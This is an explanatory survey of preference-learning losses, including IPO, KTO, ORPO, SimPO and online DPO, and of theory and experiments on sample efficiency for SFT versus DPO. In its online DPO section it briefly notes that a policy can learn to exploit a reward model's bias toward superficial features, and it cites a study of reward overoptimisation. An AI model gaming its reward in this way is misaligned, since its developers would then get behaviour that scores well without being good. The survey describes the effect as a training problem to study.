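*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proposed IPO (identity preference optimisation) because the logistic loss has no minimum. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and labellers always prefer A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 100% chance of A winning requires an infinite difference in reward, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the probability of B approaches zero. A larger $\beta$ changes how quickly the loss falls, but minimising it still pushes the probability of B towards zero.

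IPO gives the difference between the two log-ratios a fixed target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

The loss is zero when the margin is 1/2. (Tang and colleagues' version has its target at 1, which amounts to doubling $\beta$ and rescaling the loss.) In the example, the policy that minimises this loss gives A a probability of $\sigma(1/2\beta)$, so $\beta$ again controls how far the policy moves:

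| $\beta$ | Probability of A, DPO | Probability of A, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 62.2% |
| 10 | 100% | 51.2% |

People rarely agree completely, and their disagreement gives DPO a finite target. If 80% of labels favour response A over response B, the best reward margin between them is $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39. But most datasets contain one label per pair, which makes every preference look unanimous and the target infinite. Even with three labellers per pair, all three would choose A 51% of the time in this example. The reward model in RLHF has the same infinite target, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it underfits in practice, and that this helps keep the final policy close to the reference model. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it lacks this effect.

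Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the effect on toy problems with three possible responses and one label for each pair. DPO gave all the probability to the response that won both its comparisons, at every regularisation strength they tried. It also drove the probability of responses that never won towards zero. They expect the second effect to be much more common in real data, because a small dataset will include many responses only once, and some of those will have lost.

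These runs lasted 18,000 steps on a handful of labels. A language model is usually trained on each pair only one to three times and uses the same weights for every prompt, so it has much less opportunity to push any single margin to infinity. Tang and colleagues also consider the logistic loss reasonably well behaved in practice, because real preferences are almost never deterministic. Still, the concern extends beyond toy problems. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found IPO less prone to overoptimisation than DPO.

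IPO also avoids the Bradley-Terry assumption. It maximises the average probability of beating a response drawn from the data, whereas DPO in effect maximises the log-odds. Raising that probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, and raising it from 89% to 99% adds 2.50, but IPO weights the two improvements equally. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO has the drawback of setting the same target margin for every pair. Training therefore widens the margin for pairs that were nearly tied and limits it for pairs with an obvious winner.

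SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback) appeared in May 2023, the same month as DPO. The original loss, which Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, proposed, differs from the hinge in the first table in two ways:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC-HF}} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) + \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$$

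The first term compares log-probabilities directly, without subtracting those of a reference model. With $\delta = 1$, the value Zhao and colleagues used, it reaches zero once the chosen response is 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one. The second term is an SFT loss on a target response $y^*$, such as a human-written summary. This loss keeps the policy close to the SFT model without holding a second copy of the model in memory. Direct comparison suits summaries of similar length better than open-ended chat, where lengths vary widely.

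### KTO: single responses instead of pairs

DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF all need two responses to the same prompt. Many products collect something simpler, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down on one answer. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) can learn from these single verdicts. Its loss for one response is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\left[1-\sigma\big(\beta\,(h_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big)\right] & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\ \lambda_U\left[1-\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - h_\theta(x,y))\big)\right] & \text{if } y \text{ is bad} \end{cases}$$

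The reference point $z_0$ replaces the missing second response. It is an estimate of the KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses. Training therefore raises the log-ratio of a good response above that average and lowers the log-ratio of a bad one below it.

KTO is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In their prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) explains that the sigmoid has roughly this shape. The two weights, $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, let developers correct for unbalanced data, an advantage that *SLIME* (2026) emphasises. With 1,000 good responses and 10,000 bad ones, setting $\lambda_D$ to 10 and $\lambda_U$ to 1 gives the two groups equal total weight.

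KTO also treats surprising labels differently from DPO. When a pair's margin is −5, DPO gives it a weight of 0.993, close to the maximum. When a response marked as good is equally far below KTO's reference point, the slope of the sigmoid is only 0.007, compared with 0.25 at the reference point itself, so the response has almost no effect on training. This limits the damage from wrong labels, but it also means the model learns little from the correctly labelled examples it currently gets most wrong.

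*KTO* (2024) reports results that match or exceed those of methods that use pairs, and concludes that no single loss is best in every setting. Developers who already have pairs can split each one into a good and a bad example. This loses some information, because a rejected response may be a good answer that was paired with a better one.

### ORPO: one stage instead of two

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) combines SFT and preference training, so a developer can apply it directly to a base model. Let $p_w$ and $p_l$ be the typical token probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, calculated as geometric means. The loss is

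$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p_w - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)$$

The first term of the ORPO loss is the SFT loss on the chosen response, averaged over its tokens. The second compares the odds of the chosen and rejected responses. If $p_w$ is 0.8 and $p_l$ is 0.5, the odds are 4 and 1, and the second term contributes $-\log 0.8$, or 0.22, when $\lambda = 1$. The SFT term keeps raising the probability of chosen responses while the odds term separates them from rejected ones. ORPO needs no reference model.

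Merging SFT and preference training into one stage saves a training run but seems to lower quality. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback both ways. ORPO in a single stage reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval. SFT followed by ORPO's odds term alone reached 24.1%, about the same as the 23.4% for SFT followed by DPO. Keeping the SFT term in the second stage lowered the result to 13.4%. The odds term already raises the probability of the chosen response, so the SFT term may have been redundant.

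### SimPO: average log-probability and a target margin

SimPO (simple preference optimisation) also drops the reference model. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response and $\gamma$ is the target margin. SimPO trains on the policy's own probabilities, which narrows the gap that DPO can leave between the implicit reward and the responses the policy is most likely to generate. Averaging over tokens also keeps a response from scoring lower just because it is longer, and it should weaken the incentive DPO can create for long responses.

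Suppose a chosen response has 200 tokens and a log-probability of −160, while a rejected one has 50 tokens and a log-probability of −50. The rejected response is far more probable in total, but SimPO compares averages per token, and the chosen response has the higher average, −0.8 against −1.0. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the values in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), the scaled difference is 0.4, which is 0.6 below the target of $\gamma$. The loss is therefore 1.04, and the pair still has a weight of 0.65 even though it is already ranked correctly. To reach the target, the averages must differ by $\gamma/\beta$, or 0.5 per token.

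SimPO has no reference model, so $\beta$ only scales the scores, and nothing in the loss keeps the policy near its starting point. Developers have to rely on a low learning rate and a short training run to keep it there.

### Whether the variants beat DPO

The papers that introduced these methods usually reported an improvement over DPO, but they used different models, data and amounts of tuning. By 2025 the usual view, which *ConfPO* (2025) repeats, was that SimPO clearly beat DPO on chat benchmarks while most other variants had no consistent advantage.

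Gorbatovski and colleagues tested that view by giving eight methods the same SFT models and preference data. They tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each method and compared the best results. On Reddit summaries, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model won 91.2% of comparisons after DPO, 91.4% after IPO, 91.6% after SimPO and 90.2% after ORPO. These differences are within sampling error for a test of 500 prompts.

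The methods differed more on general instructions. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate was 2.6% after SFT alone. Preference training raised it to 19.0% with DPO, 19.1% with IPO, 20.9% with ORPO and 21.5% with SimPO. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so SimPO's lead over DPO could be due to chance. On Mistral 7B, SimPO again did best on ArenaHard, but IPO had the highest length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval. None of the alternatives consistently beat a well-tuned DPO.

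There was a larger difference between losses that compare the two responses in a pair and losses that raise the chosen response and lower the rejected one separately. The four methods with separate terms scored between 13.5% and 17.3% on ArenaHard, lower than all four methods that compare responses. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that separate terms use up some of the model's capacity by shifting all the scores for a prompt together, without improving the ranking. The gap was unclear on the 3-billion-parameter model. They did not test KTO, which also scores responses one at a time, so their result is a reason for caution about KTO but not evidence against it.

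Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared more variants with less tuning, training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on school mathematics five times each with DPO and 19 alternatives. DPO averaged 49.8% correct answers. ORPO did best with 53.9%, but its lead was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 38.2%. Five runs per method are too few to rule out a gain of a few points, so the experiment doesn't show that the losses are interchangeable.

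The SimPO result also needs care, because Li set $\beta$ to 0.1 and $\gamma$ to 0.5. To meet the target margin, the average log-probabilities of the two responses would have to differ by 5 per token, a factor of 148 in typical token probability. No realistic pair comes close, so all pairs keep nearly the same weight throughout training, much as in the unweighted unlikelihood training that broke down on Reddit summaries. Yet with the same settings at 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored higher than DPO, 85.8% to 83.9%. Poor settings alone therefore cannot explain the reversal, though they may explain why the small model failed.

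Variants with more settings take more runs to tune. *SimPER* (2025) counts one setting in the loss for IPO, two each for SLiC-HF and SimPO, and three for KTO. Trying four values of each setting would take 4, 16 and 64 runs respectively, before any search over learning rates. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, considers the choice of algorithm far less important than the starting model and the data. The comparisons support plain DPO as the default when preference pairs are available, KTO when each response is judged on its own, and SimPO or ORPO when memory is limited.

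### Online and iterative DPO

All these comparisons used fixed datasets. Online DPO keeps the loss and replaces the data as training proceeds:

1. The current policy writes two or more responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A person, a language model acting as judge, or a reward model picks the better and the worse response.
3. The DPO loss updates the policy on the new pairs.
4. The updated policy writes the responses for the next batch.

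Iterative DPO follows the same steps in a few large rounds, often with thousands of prompts each. Developers can keep the original SFT model as the reference throughout or replace it with the latest policy after each round. Replacing it lets the policy move further from the original model.

Labels on fresh responses can correct the policy's current mistakes, whereas a fixed dataset may contain mistakes that the policy never made or no longer makes. Sampling responses from the current policy also brings DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model closer to the KL penalty in RLHF. Tang and colleagues show that ordinary DPO penalises this movement only on the responses in the dataset, while the KL penalty in RLHF applies to the policy's own responses. A policy trained with ordinary DPO can therefore stay close to the reference model on the dataset's responses but drift from it on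 the responses it generates.

The main work is generating and labelling responses. Zhao and colleagues' experiments with SLiC-HF give an idea of the scale, although they sampled in only one round, from the SFT model. Their 770-million-parameter model generated eight summaries per post, and an 11-billion-parameter ranking model compared them in a knockout tournament, which takes seven comparisons. Covering all 117,000 training posts would require 936,000 summaries and 819,000 comparisons by a model 14 times the size of the one in training. The ranking model was trained on 64,000 human comparisons.

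This extra work improved results only modestly. Training directly on the human comparisons gave a win rate of 82.9% against human-written summaries, and training on the newly ranked summaries gave 86.2%. Replacing the ranking model with a reward model that scored one summary at a time, while keeping the same SFT targets, gave 82.4%, no better than direct training. Even the 86.2% may be too high, because the ranking model that labelled the training pairs also judged the results. However, the direct run was less stable. Its summaries kept getting longer, and Zhao and colleagues used the ranking model to choose when to stop.

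Online DPO with a reward model needs every model in a standard PPO system except the critic. Unlike PPO, DPO uses only which response the reward model scores higher, not the size of the difference, so errors in the scores do no harm as long as the order is right. But if the reward model consistently favours a superficial feature, the policy can learn to exploit that bias. Human labellers could replace the reward model, but training would have to wait for them in every round. A language model judge needs no extra training, but developers still have to pay for its judgements, and its biases affect the labels.

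The table compares the original form of each method.

| Method | Data needed | Reference model | Length normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preference pairs | Yes | No |
| IPO | Preference pairs | Yes | No |
| SLiC-HF | Preference pairs and target responses for the SFT term | No | No |
| KTO | Single responses marked good or bad | Yes | No |
| ORPO | Preference pairs | No | Yes |
| SimPO | Preference pairs | No | Yes |
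| Online or iterative DPO | Prompts and a judge, reward model or human labellers | Yes | No |

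## What statistical theory says about how many examples are needed

### What one example can convey

A comparison label has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information. It carries less when the outcome is predictable, averaging 0.47 bits if one response would win 90% of the time. A demonstration carries far more. Its information content in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave it beforehand, so a 200-token response with a natural log-probability of −160 carries about 231 bits.

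Most of those bits have little to do with what people prefer, such as the writer's choice of "begin" over "start" or of putting the date before the place, but SFT trains the model on all of them. A preference pair also contains text, but if the model being trained wrote both responses, the label is the only new information about people's preferences. If a person or a stronger model wrote the chosen response, the pair also includes a demonstration.

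How many examples a method needs depends on how far each one narrows down the unknowns that determine good behaviour, so counting bits doesn't settle which method needs fewer. A one-bit label can sometimes narrow them down more than the data it describes. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (Jourdan and Flammarion, 2026) gives the simple case of estimating the centre of a bell curve from $n$ numbers drawn from it. Averaging the numbers gives an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If each number also has a label for whether it lies within a known distance of the centre, each label rules out some possible centres. The labels on the numbers nearest the boundary rule out so many that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$. With 10,000 numbers, the error is then of the order of 0.0001 instead of 0.01.

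The faster rate requires error-free labels and a method that treats each one as a strict constraint. With labels that follow the noisy Bradley-Terry model, the rate returns to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Human preferences are noisy and DPO uses a smooth logistic loss, so we have no reason to expect the faster rate from DPO.

### DPO and RLHF with unlimited data

Most theorems on sample efficiency compare DPO with RLHF, not with SFT. DPO and RLHF learn from the same preference pairs, so these theorems show how well DPO uses its pairs, but not whether a developer should collect the next thousand labels as pairs or as demonstrations.

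In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) first assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation. The outcome then depends on which rewards the reward model can represent and which policies the language model can represent. They call a class of models realizable if it contains the true reward (for reward models) or the best policy (for language models).

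| Reward models | Policies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | RLHF and DPO both reach the best policy |
| Adequate | Too limited | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better |
| Too limited | Adequate | DPO does at least as well as RLHF, and sometimes better |
| Too limited | Too limited | Either can win, but they tie if both classes can express the same rewards |

Gopalan and colleagues' example with three responses belongs in the second row. Shi and colleagues add that online DPO cannot always close that gap, even with a sampling scheme designed to do so. In the third row, RLHF trains the policy against a distorted reward, which DPO avoids. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) had already found in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* that an inadequate reward class leaves RLHF with an error that more data cannot remove, whereas DPO can reduce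 the corresponding error by adjusting $\beta$.

Shi and colleagues reproduced these patterns with GPT-2-large, comparing RLHF with online DPO. RLHF performed better when they froze half of the policy's layers and used a perfect reward model, while online DPO performed better when they trained the whole policy but only the last part of the reward model. They argue that real systems are more likely to have an inadequate policy than an inadequate reward model of the same size, because the policy's choice of each token has to account for how good the rest of the response will be. This is plausible, but they did not measure it in a large model.

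### How many pairs a sparse reward needs

With limited data, the number of adjustable values matters. Nika and colleagues studied linear rewards and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of features, apart from normalisation. If the reward has $d_R$ adjustable values, the policy has $d_P$ and there are $n$ pairs, the part of the shortfall that comes from limited data shrinks as

$$\text{RLHF: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

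DPO's term seems to shrink faster, but a larger $\beta$ also keeps the policy further from the highest reward, by an amount proportional to $\beta$. Setting $\beta$ in proportion to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ balances these two effects and makes DPO's rate $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. If the policy has four times as many adjustable values as the reward, DPO then needs about four times as many pairs for the same guarantee.

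Shi and colleagues show that DPO can be at a disadvantage even when the two numbers are equal. In their example, the model writes two tokens, and the reward for the first is sparse, depending on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model only has to learn those $k$ features. The policy also has to account for which second tokens each first token leads to. That depends on the reference model's probabilities and can involve all $d$ features, so the sparsity disappears.

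The table shows how fast the error shrinks, measured as the average squared error in the reward differences between paired responses. The last column sets $d = 1{,}000$, $k = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ and ignores constant factors.

| Method | Rate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learning with a strict limit of $k$ features | $k\log d/n$ | 0.00007 |
| Reward learning with a practical estimator | $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ | 0.008 |
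| DPO | $d/n$ | 0.001 |

Since $\log 1{,}000$ is about 6.9, $k\log d$ is about 69, so reward learning with the strict limit needs roughly 14 times fewer pairs than DPO. To reach an error of 0.001, reward learning would need about 69,000 pairs and DPO would need a million.

The strict limit is hard to use, though, because finding the best 10 features out of 1,000 could mean searching about $10^{23}$ combinations. The practical estimator replaces the limit with a penalty on the size of the weights, and its guarantee is eight times worse than DPO's in this example. Shi and colleagues' proof that DPO can do no better than $d/n$ requires $n$ to be at least of the order of $d^2$, and in that range the practical estimator's guarantee is never better than DPO's. The estimator may do better than its guarantee, but the theorem doesn't show that it beats DPO. The proof also doesn't cover responses of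 three or more tokens.

The factor of 14 also assumes that only 1% of features matter. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement on a real reward model in which 4.2% to 7.5% of the features were enough. With 1,000 features, that reduces the factor to between 1.9 and 3.4. In their own experiment, a separate GPT-2 reward model was more data-efficient than DPO's implicit reward, as the theorem predicts, with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs on safety and helpfulness. This is better evidence than the two-token example that the effect occurs in language models, but it covers only one small model.

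### Responses that nobody compared

Extra pairs help only if they include the right comparisons. DPO is particularly vulnerable to poor coverage, which means that the training responses don't adequately represent the kinds of response the trained model might give. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that a policy can minimise the DPO loss while behaving arbitrarily on responses outside the dataset.

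Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the reference model gives A and B a probability of 40% each and C 20%. The dataset compares only A with B, and A wins 73% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss is lowest when A is 2.7 times as probable as B. Both of these policies meet that condition:

| Policy | A | B | C | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58.5% | 21.5% | 20% | 0.09 |
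| Second | 7.3% | 2.7% | 90% | 1.16 |

The DPO loss is the same for both policies, even if C is a terrible answer, whereas RLHF's KL penalty would penalise the second. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song et al., 2024) used this difference to prove that offline methods such as DPO and IPO need stronger coverage than online RLHF. RLHF can still go wrong, because its reward model wasn't trained on C either and might score it too highly. Nika and colleagues' error bounds for both DPO and RLHF grow when the pairs barely vary in some feature that matters.

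In practice, training starts from the reference model and takes small steps, so it doesn't pick a policy at random from those with the lowest loss. What happens to C depends on how the network generalises from A and B. Sampling new responses from the policy during training reduces that dependence. If the policy did move to 90% on C, about 18% of newly sampled pairs would compare C with A or B, and their labels would lower C's probability. However, sampling cannot help with a good response that the policy almost never writes. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) found that offline methods can work well when the best responses are already likely under the reference model.

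Coverage of whole responses is a demanding condition, because small differences in token probabilities multiply. If each of 20 tokens is twice as likely under the policy as in the data, the whole response is about a million times as likely. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) derives a bound for preference learning, including DPO, that requires coverage only of individual steps. This is a large improvement when many routes pass through the same intermediate states. It helps less with ordinary text generation, where the state is everything written so far, so covering the last step means covering the whole response.

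### Which pairs are worth labelling

Models can write extra responses cheaply, while human labels are expensive. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, therefore propose generating many responses and labelling only the most informative pairs. They prove that DPO's shortfall from the best policy is proportional, up to constants, to

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big)$$

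The matrix $I$ measures how strongly each direction in the policy's parameters affects its behaviour, and $\Sigma_D$ measures how much information the selected pairs provide about each direction. The dagger marks a generalised inverse, and the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, adds up the diagonal entries. The quantity is large when the pairs provide little information about a direction that strongly affects the policy's behaviour.

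Suppose only length and tone matter, they matter equally, and each pair tests one of them. If 90% of the pairs test length, the trace is $1/0.9 + 1/0.1 = 11.1$. An even split gives $1/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 4$, so it needs 36% as many labels for the same guarantee.

The ideal selection depends on the best policy, which nobody knows in advance. Han and colleagues use the reference model instead and prove that this works if it is close enough to the best policy. In tests with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, they selected 50% or 60% of 160,800 dialogue pairs. Their selections gave higher win rates than arbitrary selections of the same size at every sampling temperature tested. In simulations, favouring responses with high probability under the reference model did worse even than choosing pairs uniformly.

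*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) identifies two properties that make a reward easier to learn. The first is large differences in reward between responses, which make a moderate error less likely to reverse a ranking. The second is connectivity, because labels can rank two responses only if a chain of comparisons links them. For example, ten thousand comparisons among polite answers and ten thousand among rude ones cannot show whether people prefer politeness. In simulations, connectivity and accuracy fell when the rejected responses were all very bad or all nearly as good as the chosen ones.

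They then trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback. Accuracy was 82.2% with pairs from UltraFeedback itself, 78.4% with SHP, 74.8% with PKU-SafeRLHF and 74.0% with HH-RLHF, a range of about eight points for the same number of pairs. Their two measures explain only part of this difference, since HH-RLHF scored higher than PKU-SafeRLHF on both but did not produce a more accurate reward model. DPO's implicit reward may respond differently from the separate reward models tested here.

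### When judging is easier than writing

A reward model trained on a set of pairs cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs do, and sampling new responses from the policy adds none. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that RLHF and DPO have the same solution for any number of pairs if both can represent the same rewards, the policy can represent the solution and optimisation is exact. In practice, however, RLHF and online DPO often do better than offline DPO.

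They reproduced the gap in a closely controlled experiment, training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on the same pairs, and from the same SFT model, as ordinary DPO. For online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, used the reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained on those pairs with the same DPO loss and settings. Online DPO beat ordinary DPO, and it also improved a model already trained with ordinary DPO, without any new human labels. When the SFT model had written all the original pairs, online DPO starting from that model did only about as well as ordinary DPO, but it still helped when applied after ordinary DPO. The benefit therefore doesn't depend entirely on training the reward model on responses from many different sources. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely helped.

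Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a response can be simpler than writing one. To judge routes through a maze, a model needs to learn only that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce a route it has to know which way to turn at every junction. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, a reward model can learn the rule from the pairs, and reinforcement learning can then search for a policy that satisfies it, whereas DPO has to learn the policy directly from the pairs. In support of this, they found that reward models much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy.

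This evidence supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, and it comes from a single summarisation task. It also weakens a common argument for DPO. Comparisons may be easy to give because judging is easier than writing, but a model trained with DPO still has to learn how to write from them. The saving in data mainly benefits methods that train a separate judge, including online DPO with a reward model.

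### SFT as reward learning

SFT, like DPO, can be described as learning a reward. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024) shows this for a choice among a fixed set of responses. It assumes that people write each response with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward. SFT then sets each response's probability to its share of the demonstrations, and those shares imply a reward.

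Suppose $\beta = 1$ and 100 demonstrations contain response A 60 times, B 30 times and C 10 times. A is twice as common as B, which implies a reward difference of $\log 2$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the same difference would make A win two thirds of its comparisons with B. The 90 demonstrations of A or B therefore give the same amount of information about that difference as 90 comparisons would, and the full set also gives information about C.

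In this model, demonstrations are efficient for learning what people usually write, but comparisons are more efficient for distinguishing between rare responses. If people write each of two responses 1% of the time, it takes about 5,000 demonstrations to learn as much about their relative merit as from 100 direct comparisons. The model's weak point is its assumption that people write what they would prefer to read, since hurried writers may mostly produce short answers that they would reject in a comparison.

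Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, extend the idea to language models. They show that the aim of matching an expert's behaviour while staying close to the base model leads to the ordinary SFT loss under one measure of mismatch. The implicit reward has the same log-ratio form as in DPO, but the reference model's log-probability is a constant that drops out of the gradient, so nothing in the loss keeps SFT close to the base model. As a partial remedy, they suggest a lower SFT learning rate, which raised the win rate after subsequent DPO by up to six points, from 15.6% to 21.5%. A lower rate could help for other reasons, such as less overfitting, so the gain is only weak support for the theory. The derivation also gives no estimate of how many demonstrations SFT needs. Starting from DPO instead, Swamy and colleagues prove that a linear version of online DPO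 with demonstrations as the chosen responses has the same expected gradient as SFT.

### A theorem that compares SFT with DPO

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) provide a rare direct comparison of SFT and DPO in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*. They consider a writing assistant whose users edit its drafts. Both methods can learn from the same edits. SFT trains on the edited version, while DPO treats it as the chosen response and the original draft as the rejected one.

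For SFT, the number of examples that guarantees an error of $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, but there is also an error floor that more data cannot remove. The floor is proportional to at most

$$(1-\gamma)\,D$$

where $\gamma$ is the lowest probability that a user turns a draft straight into the ideal response, and $D$ is the distance between the original policy and the best one. If users always finish the job, $\gamma$ is 1 and the floor vanishes. If they usually make only one or two improvements, SFT learns to produce half-corrected drafts.

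DPO has no such floor, because it learns from the direction of each edit. But its guarantee requires more examples when coverage is poor, and the required number also grows as $1/\beta^2$ and with the largest reward difference the policy can express. With $\beta = 0.1$ and differences of up to 2, the formula gives about 9,000 times as many examples as the SFT formula, even with perfect coverage and ignoring constants. These numbers are sufficient for a guarantee, but training may need fewer, so they don't show which method is more efficient in practice.

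The DPO result also relies on the assumption that people edit in a way that makes the pairs follow the Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues warn that this model may not fit when the chosen response is an edited version of the rejected one, because the two are not independent.

Misra and colleagues tested the prediction on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with a larger language model acting as the user. "Strong" users edited drafts to satisfy all their hidden preferences, while "weak" users addressed only some of them at a time. The table gives the average amount of editing that strong users did after training, so lower is better.

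| Method | Summaries, strong edits | Summaries, weak edits | Emails, strong edits | Emails, weak edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the theory predicts, SFT lost nearly all its benefit on summaries when the edits were only partial, although the effect on emails was small. DPO did better than SFT on emails with both kinds of edit. On summaries, DPO's lead with weak edits was within the variation between runs, and with strong edits DPO did worse than no training. Even after the team tuned the settings, the DPO models tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, and the team had to cut off the repetitions before scoring. The bounds assume that training finds the best solution, so they don't cover failures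 of this kind.

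## Experiments that give both methods the same data budget

Researchers have run experiments to find the best way to divide a budget between demonstrations and preference pairs, because theory does not predict it. They fix the number or cost of the training examples, divide them between SFT and DPO in several ways, and compare the trained models. With a few hundred examples, SFT alone has produced the best models. With several thousand, the best results have usually come from training on a modest number of demonstrations and then on a larger number of pairs. DPO without SFT has mostly done poorly.

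### Early experiments in robotics and video games

The idea of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons is older than DPO. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, tested it with simulated users who taught a program how they wanted a car, a spacecraft or a robot arm to behave. Each user's hidden reward was a weighted sum of a few features, such as the car's speed and its distance from other vehicles, and the program had to estimate the weights.

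One demonstration and 10 comparisons gave as accurate an estimate as 30 comparisons alone in driving, 35 in landing the spacecraft and 20 in moving the arm, so the demonstration replaced 10 to 25 comparisons. On the arm task, however, starting with three demonstrations gave worse results than starting with one. Good demonstrations are hard to produce on that task, and Bıyık and colleagues believe that the poor ones pushed the estimate away from the true weights.

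Two years earlier, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, had combined demonstrations with comparisons on nine video games. One neural network learned a reward from comparisons between clips of less than two seconds, and another learned to play for that reward. Starting from demonstrations, the method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games with about 1,000 comparisons. The demonstrations also typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone produced no progress, because an untrained agent rarely reaches the rewarding parts of these games and the labeller has only uninformative clips to compare.

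The exact savings don't apply to language models. Most of the labels came from a program that knew the true reward, both groups learned a separate reward, and the robots' rewards had only a few unknown weights. But DPO on base models has a problem much like the one in Montezuma's Revenge.

### SFT on chosen responses in the first DPO experiments

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they included SFT on chosen responses among their baselines. For summarisation, they took a GPT-J model already trained with SFT on human-written summaries, and trained copies of it on the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 then judged the models' summaries against human-written ones. SFT on the chosen summaries brought no significant improvement over the starting model, while DPO reached a win rate of about 61% and PPO 57%.

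Both methods used the same prompts and the same chosen summaries, so DPO's advantage must have come from the rejected summaries and the different loss. This setting was hard for SFT, though, because a similar model had written the chosen summaries, so imitating them could teach GPT-J little that it couldn't already do. SFT might have gained much more from expert-written summaries.

The judge may also have exaggerated the gap. In a separate test, people and GPT-4 each compared summaries from the DPO model and from the original SFT model with summaries from PPO. People preferred the DPO summaries to PPO's 58% of the time and the SFT summaries to PPO's 43% of the time, a 15-point gap. GPT-4's figures were 54% and 32%, a 22-point gap. Chance could explain the discrepancy, because the human figure for SFT comes from only 122 judgements. Most later comparisons also rely on model judges, but they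 rarely check them against people even this much.

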